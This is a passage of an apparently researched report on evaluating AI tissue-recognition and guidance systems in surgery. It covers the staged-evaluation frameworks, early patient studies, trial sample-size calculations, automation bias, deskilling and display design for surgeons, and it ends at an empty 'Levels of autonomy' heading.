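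Before the first assisted operation, developers can run the software on live video without showing the surgeon its output. Cosma and colleagues recommend this silent testing because it reveals delays, crashes and mistakes before they can influence an operation. A team in Strasbourg has tested SurgFlow, its software for gallbladder surgery, in this way. According to BJS Academy's *AI assistance in the operating room*, SurgFlow runs several networks at once to follow the anatomy, instruments and stage of the operation.

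The IDEAL framework (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study) sets out a similar path for all new operations and surgical devices. It dates from 2009 and was last updated in 2019, according to *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation*. Surgery needs its own path because results depend heavily on the surgeon's skill and developers keep changing a device after the first operations, as *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* explains. Surgeons and patients may also have strong preferences that make randomisation difficult.

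| Stage | Purpose | Patients and design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prepare for use in patients | No patients; recordings, models and simulators |
| 1, Idea | Show that the device can work in a person | Fewer than ten, highly selected |
| 2a, Development | Refine the device until it is stable | A few selected patients in a single group |
| 2b, Exploration | Agree on who should have it and how to use it | Larger studies at several hospitals, pilot randomised trials |
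| 3, Assessment | Compare it with standard treatment | Usually a randomised trial |
| 4, Long-term study | Find rare or late problems | Registries of routine operations |

The patient numbers for stages 1 and 2a come from *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*. Many research teams don't use IDEAL, and some use it inappropriately, according to *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation*. Patient numbers are a poor guide to the maturity of AI. An algorithm may have learned from millions of past images but have no evidence from live use behind it, as *From scanner to scalpel* points out.

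DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the first live studies of AI that supports medical decisions, roughly IDEAL stages 1 and 2a. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts helped write it, and it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, how people work with the system, and preparation for larger trials. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. For example, researchers have to state who the intended users are, how the system fits into patients' care and what effect it should have on them. The guideline sets no minimum standard for how well the software performs, so a study can follow every item and still find that the software is useless. Later trials have two other guidelines, SPIRIT-AI for the plan and CONSORT-AI for the results.

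### The first patients in London

*First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) followed both IDEAL and DECIDE-AI. The team tested live segmentation at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London, during operations to remove pituitary tumours through the nose with a hand-held endoscope. The software outlines the sella, the hollow in the skull that holds the pituitary gland. After the first operation, the team added outlines of the carotid arteries on either side.

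The June 2026 preprint *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery* reported on six patients. The system worked in four operations and failed before the other two. The final paper, published in October, added two successful operations, bringing the total to six successes out of eight.

Both failures happened on the same day and had the same cause. After a restart, the computer kept trying to start from an unavailable network instead of loading its operating system normally. The team discovered this in its routine check before surgery, so the surgeons operated without the AI. Removing the network options and updating the computer's built-in software solved the problem. Testing segmentation accuracy would not have revealed this fault, which is a good reason to start with a handful of patients.

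The outlines appeared on a secondary monitor, which was off until someone pressed a foot pedal, and the surgeon's main picture stayed unchanged. The preprint describes the system as an educational aid. According to Syfrah (2026), a copy of the trial's registry entry, the original plan was to show the output on tablets to trainee surgeons and nurses, not to the lead surgeon. In the end, the team used the overlay briefly to check the anatomy just before opening the bone and the membrane behind it. Surgeons routinely use conventional navigation and an ultrasound probe at the same point. This cautious design limited both the harm a wrong outline could do and any benefit from the system.

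The software was much better at finding the sella than the carotid arteries. Khan and colleagues first trained it on video frames from 97 patients and tested it on frames from 13 others. The Dice score was 0.86 for the sella and 0.22 for the carotid arteries. Recall for the arteries was 0.14, so the model missed 86% of the artery pixels, which mattered most for avoiding a catastrophic injury. The screen could also show a confidence percentage for a structure, but the software calculated it only from the pixels it had labelled as that structure, so missing a stretch of artery didn't lower the percentage.

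The team retrained the model between operating days and used four versions in six operations. This is normal at stage 1, but it means the results don't come from a single finished product. In one of the last two patients, the carotid outlines were more accurate than in earlier operations. Earlier surgery and a spreading tumour had distorted the other patient's anatomy, and only the sella was visible.

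Khan and colleagues recorded no significant distraction of the surgeon and no complications caused by the AI. In one operation the surgeons noticed a delay, which software timers measured at about 100 ms. Team members rated the system's feasibility at 4.8 out of 5 and their trust in it at 4.3 out of 7. Only four people used the system, and the lead surgeon in every operation, Hani Marcus, had helped check the training labels. Surgeons who weren't involved in the project might rate it lower.

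### The operation in the news

In August 2026, news outlets reported that AI had guided brain surgery for the first time. *AI guides live brain surgery in the UK to save patient's sight* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) reports that AI guided the operation live and that the surgery saved the sight of the patient, Rhys Hibbert. This was almost certainly the first operation in the London study, not a later advance. A Pituitary Foundation article that Marcus co-wrote links Hibbert's operation to the study. Hibbert also matches the first patient in Khan and colleagues' results, a man of 48 with a pituitary tumour of at least 10 mm. He was 48 and had an 11 mm tumour when surgeons operated on him in May, according to The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind*.

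According to the study, the version of the AI used in the first operation marked only the sella, although news reports said it highlighted nerves and blood vessels. It also wrongly marked part of a carotid artery as sella, colouring an area the surgeon must avoid as if it were the place to enter. The patient had no surgical complications, and the surgeon still had the normal picture and the usual navigation tools.

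Hibbert's better eyesight is not evidence that the AI helped either, because removing a tumour that presses on the optic nerves often improves vision, with or without an overlay. The charity brainstrust also cautioned that one successful operation can't show that the AI caused the result. The "world first" claim needs qualifying too, because Khan and colleagues cite an earlier team that used AI to draw boxes around structures during live pituitary surgery. They claim only that theirs is the first series of live neurosurgical operations with pixel-level outlines that also reports clinical results and how the team used the system.

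The next phase will include 20 to 30 patients, according to Syfrah. It should involve more surgical teams, which would show whether the system works for people who didn't build it.

### Faster hernia repairs with Eureka α

Mita and colleagues tested Eureka α, already an approved product, in 54 laparoscopic groin hernia repairs done without a robot. They used the monitor with the AI colours as the main display, a more prominent role than the London team gave its system. They compared these operations with 454 repairs done at the same hospital from February 2020 until Eureka arrived in May 2025.

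The researchers used propensity score matching to make the groups more alike. They estimated how likely each patient was to be in the Eureka group from 12 characteristics, including age, weight for height and type of hernia, then paired patients from the two groups who had similar estimates. In the 53 matched pairs, operations took 38.5 minutes on average with Eureka and 49.2 minutes without it. Two patients in each group had complications.

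The 10.7-minute difference is too large to attribute to chance, but growing experience may have caused some or all of it. All the operations without Eureka came first, so the surgeon and the team were more experienced by the time they used it. Matching can't correct for this because no operation without Eureka took place in the later period. If the earlier repairs were spread evenly over the years, they happened about three years before the Eureka repairs on average, and a steady improvement of 3.6 minutes a year would explain the entire difference. That is fast progress for an experienced surgeon, so Eureka may well account for some of the difference, but the study can't show how much.

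A randomised trial would have been practical. Given the variation in operating times that Mita and colleagues observed, about 25 patients per group would give a better than 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10.7 minutes. Randomly switching Eureka on or off for the same 54 patients would therefore have shown far more clearly whether it affected operating time.

One surgeon did all the operations, so differences between surgeons couldn't affect the results, but the study doesn't show whether anyone else would become faster. A trainee might gain more from seeing the layer in colour, or might follow a false marking that an expert would ignore. Mita and colleagues also suggest that the colours helped the surgeon and the camera assistant look at the same place, but they didn't measure this.

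The complication figures are too small to show that surgery with Eureka is equally safe. Two complications in 53 patients are compatible with a true rate of 0.5% to 13% (95% confidence interval). Most of the complications were minor collections of fluid, and the study had almost no chance of detecting a change in rare nerve or vessel injuries.

### Randomised trials of live guidance

Gallbladder surgery has attracted the most trials, for good reason. Cosma and colleagues cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries in which 97% came mainly from a visual illusion that made the surgeon mistake one duct for another. Software that recognises the anatomy might prevent some of these mistakes. However, of the 39 studies of such software that the reviewers examined in detail, 24 had not gone beyond early tests or validation on the developers' own data. Eight had tested it on later cases or at other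 hospitals, six had tried it in live operations, and one had monitored it after it came into use.

The live studies are small. *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes a study in Japan in which surgeons removed ten gallbladders while watching both a normal monitor and one that marked the same four landmarks as EIRL Surgery LC. The marked picture lagged by 0.09 seconds. The surgeons found it useful, but the study had no comparison group.

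In a randomised trial in Toronto, researchers randomly assign surgeons, instead of patients, to operate with or without AI (Syfrah, 2025). This stops surgeons from using what they learn from the AI in the comparison group. Surgeons in the AI group can see green and red zones like those from Madani's team, along with text feedback on whether they have reached the critical view of safety. Experts who don't know which group a surgeon was in then judge from the recordings whether the surgeon fully reached that view.

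Veeva's *AI and safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* gives the planned size as ten surgeons and 50 patients, although Syfrah lists a target of 70 participants. Operations by the same surgeon tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent operations. The usual correction divides the number of operations by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of operations per surgeon and ρ is the correlation between them. With five operations each and a plausible ρ of 0.2, the 50 operations are worth about 28 independent ones, or 14 per group. If surgeons without AI reached the critical view in 30% of operations, those with AI would have to reach it in nearly 80% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A negative result would therefore say little about a smaller but worthwhile improvement.

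The text feedback covers the same three criteria that the experts score, so a positive result may show only that the AI teaches surgeons to meet those criteria. The researchers expected to finish collecting the main results by 30 June 2026, but Clinical Trials Finder's copy of the registry entry from that month still listed the trial as recruiting. Cosma and colleagues, who searched the literature up to 15 August, found no randomised comparison of clinical outcomes between gallbladder surgery with and without live AI.

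A second trial, in Strasbourg, tests a live reminder to follow safety principles. Decentrialz's *Smart Intraoperative Reminder to Implement Safety Principles in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* lists 40 patients at one hospital and a planned end in May 2026. The Toronto trial uses two hospitals in the same network, so neither trial can show how well the guidance works across different health systems.

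Two other randomised studies used AI outside live operations. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance*, tested AI coaching, and Cosma and colleagues report that it helped surgeons reach the critical view more often. Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026), in *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, randomised 150 surgeons to watch recordings with or without Eureka's colours, so no patient was at risk.

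Robotic surgery has even less evidence, and no comparable trial of live tissue recognition seems to exist. *World's first live AI‐assisted augmented reality (AR) robotic colon surgery* describes one bowel operation with a da Vinci Xi, in which software displayed 3D anatomy and showed tissue hidden behind instruments. The surgeon found this useful, but the team did not let the system change the operation. Leszczyńska and colleagues class the study of ureter marking in 17 robotic bladder removals as early feasibility research. The larger studies in kidney surgery test scan overlays, which are a different function from live tissue recognition.

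### Why rare injuries need thousands of patients

Suppose that 1% of patients suffer an injury in ordinary surgery and that AI halves the rate to 0.5%. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two injury rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is about 4,700 patients per group, or 9,400 in total.

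Rarer injuries require even larger trials. If an injury occurs at a small rate *p*, a trial needs about 47/*p* patients per group to show that AI halves that rate. Cosma and colleagues put major bile duct injury at roughly 0.15% to 0.36% of gallbladder removals. Halving a rate of 0.3% would take about 15,700 patients per group to show, and more if the researchers randomised surgeons instead of patients. Gallbladder removal is common enough to make such a trial possible, but many hospitals would have to take part.

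Pituitary surgery is much harder to study. The risk of injuring a major blood vessel is 0.5% to 2%, and a British surgeon does only 10 to 20 of these operations a year, according to Antena 3's *Inteligența artificială a ajutat neurochirurgii din Londra într-o operație pe creier*, a Romanian report based on BBC News. Even at 20 operations a year each, 100 surgeons would need nearly five years to operate on 9,400 patients.

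Small studies without any injuries are easy to misread for the same reason. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for the risk:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the four successful operations in the London preprint, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of injury is 53%. Adding the two later operations lowers it to 39%, so six operations can't rule out that the overlay harms a third of patients. Nobody believes it does, because the main picture is unchanged and surgeons control the display. If the ordinary risk of vessel injury is 1%, a surgeon working without AI would complete six operations with no such injury 94% of the time. The upper limit falls below 1% only after 299 operations without an injury.

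Researchers can make trials smaller by measuring an outcome more common than injury. A trial would need only about 90 independent operations per group to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of operations that reach the critical view. This is a reasonable first test, and a system that failed it would probably not justify a trial of 30,000 patients. But surgeons could reach the view more often in easy operations while injuries continued in operations on inflamed or unusual anatomy.

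### Monitoring in routine use

Once many hospitals use a product, a registry can collect more operations than most trials could. Suppose a registry records 5,000 gallbladder removals with AI, and the normal rate of major bile duct injury is 0.3%. At that rate, it should contain about 15 injuries. If hospitals investigate when the count reaches 24, chance alone would trigger an investigation about 2% of the time, while a doubling of the true rate would trigger one nearly 90% of the time.

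This works only if hospitals report every operation and every injury, including those that doctors discover after the patient goes home. They should also record whether the overlay was on and which software version was running, because an update can change the risk.

SurgSmart, which assesses the critical view of safety, is the only system in Cosma and colleagues' review to have reached this stage. *Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026) describes the platform. The follow-up tracked the quality of the critical view over several months but did not measure injuries or other patient outcomes.

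Registries are better at detecting possible harm than at proving a benefit, because surgeons choose when to use the overlay. They may turn it on mainly for difficult operations, which would make the AI look more dangerous than it is, or turn it off when bleeding obscures the image, which would make it look safer than it is.

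## How surgeons use, trust and override the guidance

In simulations and video tests, AI overlays tend to help less experienced surgeons most. Studies of medical image reading suggest that less experienced doctors are also the most likely to follow software when it is wrong. An overlay can draw a surgeon's attention away from anything it doesn't mark. Most of this evidence comes from simulators, recordings and other branches of medicine, and very little from surgeons working at a robot's console.

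### What a surgeon needs to overrule the software

Companies and hospitals rely on the surgeon to catch the software's mistakes. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) cites the World Health Organization's principle that humans should make the final decision, but warns that the person in charge may gradually become less able to catch errors. To overrule an overlay, a surgeon must notice the mistake, have evidence besides the overlay, have time to act and be able to switch the guidance off.

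Surgeons can easily dismiss colour that the software wrongly puts on a metal instrument. It is much harder for them to catch the error when the software labels the main bile duct as the cystic duct, because the label fits what they expect to see. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from an American society of endoscopic surgeons, consider plausible but wrong output especially dangerous. If the software misses a structure completely, the surgeon has no mark on the screen to question.

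Looking at the same image again is a weak check on the software's guidance, because fat or blood that misled the software can also mislead the surgeon. Cosma and colleagues point out that no output from gallbladder AI can establish that an unseen duct is absent. Better evidence comes from an ultrasound probe, a fluorescent dye or careful dissection that exposes the structure from another side.

Surgeons may have little time to judge the guidance. An instrument 5 mm from a vessel and moving toward it at 10 mm a second reaches it in half a second. In three recordings of real injuries that Ryu and colleagues studied, the movements that caused the damage lasted 10 to 18 seconds. A surgeon who notices the problem early can stop in that time, but there isn't enough time to discuss whether the software is right.

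Surgeons also need to be able to turn the guidance off easily during an operation. In the Toronto gallbladder trial, a research coordinator runs the AI, and surgeons can ask to change models or turn them off at any point, according to Veeva. Routine operations won't have a research coordinator, so hospitals would have to assign the job to a member of the team or let the surgeon control the AI directly.

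### Better scores and more work in simulated surgery

*Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, published in June 2026, reports a randomised trial of a pedal-controlled AI overlay. Nineteen neurosurgeons, 15 of them trainees, removed a simulated pituitary tumour with and without the overlay, at least two weeks apart. The trial did not involve patients or a surgical robot.

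The average technical score was 19.79 with the AI and 17.32 without it (p = 0.027). Trainees improved from 16.60 to 19.20, while the researchers describe the experts' performance as high and stable. But if all 19 surgeons completed both operations, the four experts' average also rose, from about 20.0 to 22.0. Four people are too few to show whether experts benefit less than trainees.

The surgeons also found the operation more demanding with the AI. Their average score on a workload questionnaire rose by about 19%, from 22.26 to 26.42. Some of this increase may disappear with practice, but checking an extra source of information takes effort, and a surgeon already struggling with bleeding might have no attention to spare. The researchers left over-reliance and ways of reducing mental overload for later studies.

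### Trust that follows the AI's performance

*Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* tested whether better information on the screen helps surgeons trust an AI overlay only when it is right. Researchers randomised 70 clinicians with experience of pituitary surgery, of whom 64 finished the online exercise. The clinicians outlined the sella around the pituitary gland on six video clips, first alone and then with an optional AI outline. One group saw only the AI outline, while the other also received an explanation of the model, earlier publications about it, and labels showing how reliable each outline was.

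When the AI performed best, median trust was 5.00 out of 7 in both groups. When it performed worst, trust fell to 3.67 with the outline alone and 3.00 with the explanations and labels (p = 0.035). Most of the drop happened even without the explanations and labels, presumably because the clinicians could see that the outline was poor.

Lower trust did not clearly make people more accurate. Both groups drew better outlines with the AI, and their accuracy did not differ significantly on either the best or the worst clip. The group with explanations and labels was more consistent when the AI was inaccurate. The middle half of their Dice scores spanned 0.07, compared with 0.21 in the other group, which may mean that fewer people made large errors.

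The experiment can't show whether the explanations or the labels made the difference, because the same group received both. It was also an easier test than surgery, since the clinicians could inspect a fairly large structure with no patient at risk. Confidence labels help only if the software's confidence falls when it makes a mistake, and in tests on robotic video its confidence often didn't fall.

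### Spotting real injuries on video

Ryu and colleagues tested whether Eureka's colours help surgeons notice an injury. They randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch five recordings of non-robotic laparoscopic bowel surgery with or without the colours. Three of the recordings contained a real injury. Each recording lasted two to three minutes, and the surgeons could watch it only once, at normal speed. They clicked when they thought something had gone wrong and chose the type of injury from a list. They could also report an injury at the end.

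| What the surgeons reported | With Eureka | Without Eureka |
|---|---|---|
| Ureteral injury in a routine operation | 40.0% | 22.7% |
| Same injury, reported while it was happening | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Ureteral injury in a difficult operation | 50.7% | 28.0% |
| Same injury, reported while it was happening | 18.7% | 4.0% |
| Injury to the pancreas | 77.3% | 70.7% |
| False report in a recording near the ureter | 12.0% | 9.3% |
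| False report in a recording near the pancreas | 12.0% | 20.0% |

The improvement for both ureteral injuries was statistically significant, but the differences for the pancreas and the false reports were not. Even with Eureka, about half or more of the surgeons missed each ureteral injury, and many of the others reported it only after the damage was done. A late report can still help the patient. In the routine operation, the original team didn't notice the injury, and doctors diagnosed it two days later, when the patient needed a stent to keep the ureter open.

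In that recording, Eureka had coloured a stretch of the ureter near the injury but not the injured part itself, and urine later became visible leaking from the injury. The colour may therefore have helped mainly by making surgeons look in the right area. Ryu and colleagues didn't test a simple attention cue, such as an arrow, so they can't separate this effect from better recognition of the anatomy.

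Surgeons without Japan's advanced laparoscopic certification seemed to gain more from Eureka, but a direct comparison showed no significant difference between the two groups' gains for either ureteral injury. With Eureka, recognition of the routine ureteral injury rose from 26.5% to 50.0% among uncertified surgeons and from 15.4% to 22.2% among certified surgeons. For the pancreas, certified surgeons did worse with the colours (70.4%, compared with 84.6% without). This could be chance, or the colours may have disrupted how experienced surgeons search a picture.

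All the participants knew they were looking for possible injuries, so they were probably more alert than surgeons in routine operations. One of the researchers works for Anaut, which makes Eureka, but took no part in the analysis.

### Why most suspected injuries would be false alarms

Three of the five recordings contained an injury, whereas surgeons injure a ureter in only 0.28% to 1.5% of bowel operations, according to figures that Ryu and colleagues cite. Suppose the rate is 1%, and surgeons using the overlay detect 40% of injuries and raise a false alarm in 12% of operations without one. The share of alarms that are true is

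(0.01 × 0.40) / (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.12) ≈ 3.3%

In 1,000 operations, the surgeons would find four of the ten injuries and raise about 119 false alarms. The overlay isn't the main reason so few alarms would be true. At the rates of the group without Eureka (22.7% detection and 9.3% false alarms), only 2.4% of alarms would be true. For half of the alarms to be true at 40% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.4%.

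When surgeons raise no alarm, the chance of an injury falls only from 1% to about 0.7%. The calculation also treats a whole operation as one short recording, but an operation lasts much longer and gives surgeons many more chances to raise a false alarm.

Whether 30 false alarms for each true one are acceptable depends on how the team responds to each alarm. Ryu and colleagues note that a cautious suspicion followed by a check can be good practice. If that check is a ten-second look at the ureter, it barely delays the operation. Software that stopped the operation or required a dye test each time would be a nuisance.

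### Better decisions by less experienced surgeons

The most relevant evidence for robotic surgery comes from recorded stomach cancer operations. *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy* (Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues, 2026) used video from da Vinci Xi and hinotori robots. Its 20 participants had assisted in about 100 stomach removals each, but had led a median of three.

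In one study, surgeons drew the line where they would cut the membrane beside the pancreas, and three experts rated each line. With the AI, the odds of an unsafe line were 75% lower. The design probably exaggerates the benefit, because every surgeon watched the plain video before seeing the same case with the AI. Some might have drawn a better line on a second viewing even without the AI.

The other experiment was fairer because surgeons saw different cases with and without the AI, and the order varied between two groups. They found an important artery 9.5 seconds sooner with the AI. They identified it correctly every time even without the AI, so the benefit was speed. The model's IoU for this artery was only 0.28 (a Dice score of about 0.44). This is further evidence that an imprecise mask can still show surgeons where to look.

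In a study of 36 surgeons, a deep-learning tool helped surgeons across specialities and experience levels identify pelvic nerves, vessels and ureters on video from laparoscopic and robotic operations (Nandi, 2026, *Deep-Learning Tool Improves Anatomical Recognition in Pelvic Surgery*). The ureter was the hardest structure for the model to recognise.

In a 2024 test on still images of pituitary surgery, medical students' average overlap score rose from 66.2% to 78.9% with AI, The Next Web reports. The model alone scored 79.1%, so the students could have reached their score by copying it. Copying improves the average as long as the software is better than the person, but it also repeats the software's mistakes.

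### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that this bias can lead people to act on bad advice or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In surgery, this could mean cutting a duct because the software has coloured it as safe, or cutting unmarked tissue without checking for a ureter.

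The best measurements of how doctors use AI advice come from doctors reading images. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their overall performance, but they abandoned correct judgements after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

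Experience only partly protects people from being misled by AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study in which junior readers followed the AI in 41.7% of cases that researchers had manipulated to mislead them, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. Showing which part of the image had influenced the AI cut the junior readers' rate to 20.0%. The most experienced readers still made a biased decision in about one in six of these cases.

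In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography students' accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback would raise their average accuracy if the AI were right more than 42% of the time. Average gain is a poor standard for surgery, where the harm from one wrong cut can outweigh the benefit of many slightly faster identifications.

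These studies may overstate automation bias among surgeons. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of the bias when experts did tasks from their own work. All four studies that found no bias used such tasks with experts. A surgeon has a strong reason to check the overlay, but has less time than a pathologist and cannot undo a cut.

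*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that hiding an AI's doubtful output reduced the harm from automation bias but led to more missed cases. People may assume that no warning means nothing is wrong.

Surgeons can also be too slow to accept good advice. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who has already decided which duct is which, dismisses correct AI guidance that contradicts this, and cuts the main bile duct. Training surgeons only to distrust the software would make this mistake more likely.

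### What surgeons miss outside the overlay

People who concentrate on one task often fail to notice something else in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews four experiments on whether surgical overlays make this worse.

Dixon and colleagues asked 32 surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target in a cadaver model. The 15 who saw outlines of the carotid arteries and optic nerves on the picture navigated more accurately than the 17 who saw an ordinary picture. The researchers had also placed a screw in the model and draped an optic nerve into the sinus. Only one of the 15 participants with the overlay noticed at least one of these, compared with 12 of the 17 without it.

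Dixon's team then compared an overlay with the same information on a second monitor, using 50 participants. Of the 25 people with the separate monitor, 15 noticed the screw, compared with 8 of the 25 with the overlay. Almost everyone in both groups missed the misplaced nerve, which was the more dangerous problem.

Marcus and colleagues tested five displays on 50 medical students and junior doctors, with ten people in each group. Nine of the ten without guidance noticed a stray surgical clip. Only four of ten noticed it in each of the groups using a separate display, a wire-mesh overlay, or a partly transparent overlay shown on demand, and only two of ten noticed it with a solid overlay that was always on. The results suggest that guidance distracts beginners, but the groups were too small to show which display is best.

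The fourth experiment suggests that workload may affect what surgeons notice more than an overlay does. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues showed a surgical video to 73 surgeons and trainees. About a quarter noticed a swab near the edge of the picture, and having an overlay made little difference. Only 3 of the 39 who also had to count instrument movements noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched.

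Hults and colleagues point out that three of the experiments used two unexpected objects, so noticing one could prompt people to look for another, and that it was often unclear which answers counted as noticing. None of the experiments tested live tissue recognition. Even so, it is a concern that surgeons in the simulated pituitary trial reported a higher workload with the AI.

Studies in patients rarely settle whether an overlay distracts surgeons. *Augmented Reality in Navigated Surgery*, a review of 61 clinical studies, found that researchers seldom measured usability with standard tools. The London team recorded no significant distraction in its first patients, but used the overlay only briefly. A better test would be to place harmless, unexpected objects in simulated robotic surgery and count how many surgeons notice them with the overlay on and off.

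### Whether skills fade

A trainee who always sees the ureter highlighted in colour may never learn to find it without help. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* sensibly proposes testing whether performance lasts after the guidance is removed. The most useful data come from colonoscopy, where doctors inspect the bowel with a flexible endoscope and AI marks possible polyps.

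*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in a Polish study, the share of unassisted examinations that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using AI routinely. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in patients or workload.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before AI use, 39.5% during it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the increase during AI use was significant, but the rate afterwards was no different from the rate before. Experienced doctors'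 rates hardly changed.

The trial is reassuring, but it does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. Its margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to about 23% among experienced doctors, and each doctor aimed to use the AI for only about 100 examinations. Years of daily use might have a larger effect. The less experienced doctors also seem to have learned little of lasting value from the AI, so a better score with the overlay is not evidence that a trainee has learned the anatomy.

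Trainees gain enough from overlays to justify using them under supervision. The risk is greatest when a trainee operates with little help and can't tell a good outline from a bad one. Supervisors can reduce over-reliance and skill loss by asking trainees to point out the structure before turning on the overlay, and by having them do some operations without it. Hospitals should also test trainees without AI before letting them operate alone, because the software can fail during an operation.

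### Pedals, second monitors and always-on displays

General lessons about AI are not enough to prepare surgeons for its mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend certified training on each system's known failures, its limits and when to override it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Surgeons should therefore practise with wrong and missing outlines in their first simulator sessions, before they see a long run of correct ones and stop checking.

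The way the guidance appears also determines what the team has to practise and agree on.

| Display | Main advantage | Main weakness | Training and team rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal-controlled overlay | The plain picture is the default | The surgeon may not think to check | Practise at the pedal; set fixed moments for checking; say aloud when the overlay is on |
| Second monitor | Nothing covers the main picture | A surgeon at a robot's console can't see it | Name one person to watch it; agree on short warnings and when to stop |
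| Always-on overlay | It can reveal a structure nobody was looking for | It can cover tissue and hold the surgeon's attention | Practise spotting unmarked hazards; keep a plain view for the assistant; let anyone ask for the overlay to be turned off |

A pedal that turns the overlay on and off is probably the best control to start with in robotic surgery, because the surgeon can compare the plain and marked pictures without looking away. The surgeon should identify the structure first, then press the pedal and investigate any disagreement before cutting. Checking the overlay at fixed points, such as just before clipping a duct, would make it harder to forget when it is most needed. Consoles already have pedals for the camera and energy instruments, so the new one must be hard to confuse with them. The simulated pituitary trial shows that pedal control still leaves surgeons with extra work.

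A second monitor suits the early use of a new system, when its errors are still unfamiliar. *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery*, a review, also suggests placing guidance beside the surgical view instead of over it. In robotic surgery, the bedside assistant would often have to watch the monitor while changing instruments. The team needs exact phrases, such as "stop, possible ureter on the left", because a vague "careful" won't help much. The surgeon should then stop and check with the plain picture or another method, even if the assistant is junior.

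An always-on overlay is the only one of the three that can show the console surgeon a danger that neither the surgeon nor the assistant suspected. It also gives a wrong or distracting mark the most time to do harm. Hospitals should use it only when the software makes few false markings and the team has practised with the overlay, and they should start with thin outlines instead of solid colour. The surgeon should turn it off when bleeding or smoke spoils the picture, and check the anatomy again before turning it back on.

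## When AI perception controls the robot's movement

When software steers a camera or an instrument, an error in recognising tissue can cause a wrong movement before anyone has checked it, whereas the same error shown only as a wrong colour on the screen can harm a patient only if the surgeon acts on it. Surgeons already use products that move the camera automatically, but AI systems that clip and cut internal organs by themselves are still limited to animal experiments.

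### From a wrong label to a wrong movement

In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026), software steered the endoscope while surgeons removed kidneys from live pigs with hand-held instruments. In one operation, the pig's bowel swelled until it looked like connective tissue. The surgeon was holding it steady with an ultrasonic scalpel, and the software mistook this for cutting. It moved the endoscope to follow the supposed cut, the endoscope touched the bowel, and the lens got dirty. Someone had to take over, clean the lens and restore the view. The team found no injury caused by the endoscope.

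On a display, this misreading would have been just another wrong label, but here it also spoiled the image the surgeon needed to see what was going wrong. The software was designed to ignore brief misreadings, but this one lasted too long.

Each movement also changes what the camera sees next, so movement errors, unlike wrong labels, can build on each other. This makes accuracy on recordings a poor guide to safety. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a program for robotic appendix removal. As the researchers retrained more of the program's vision network, its average error on recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

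### Levels of autonomy

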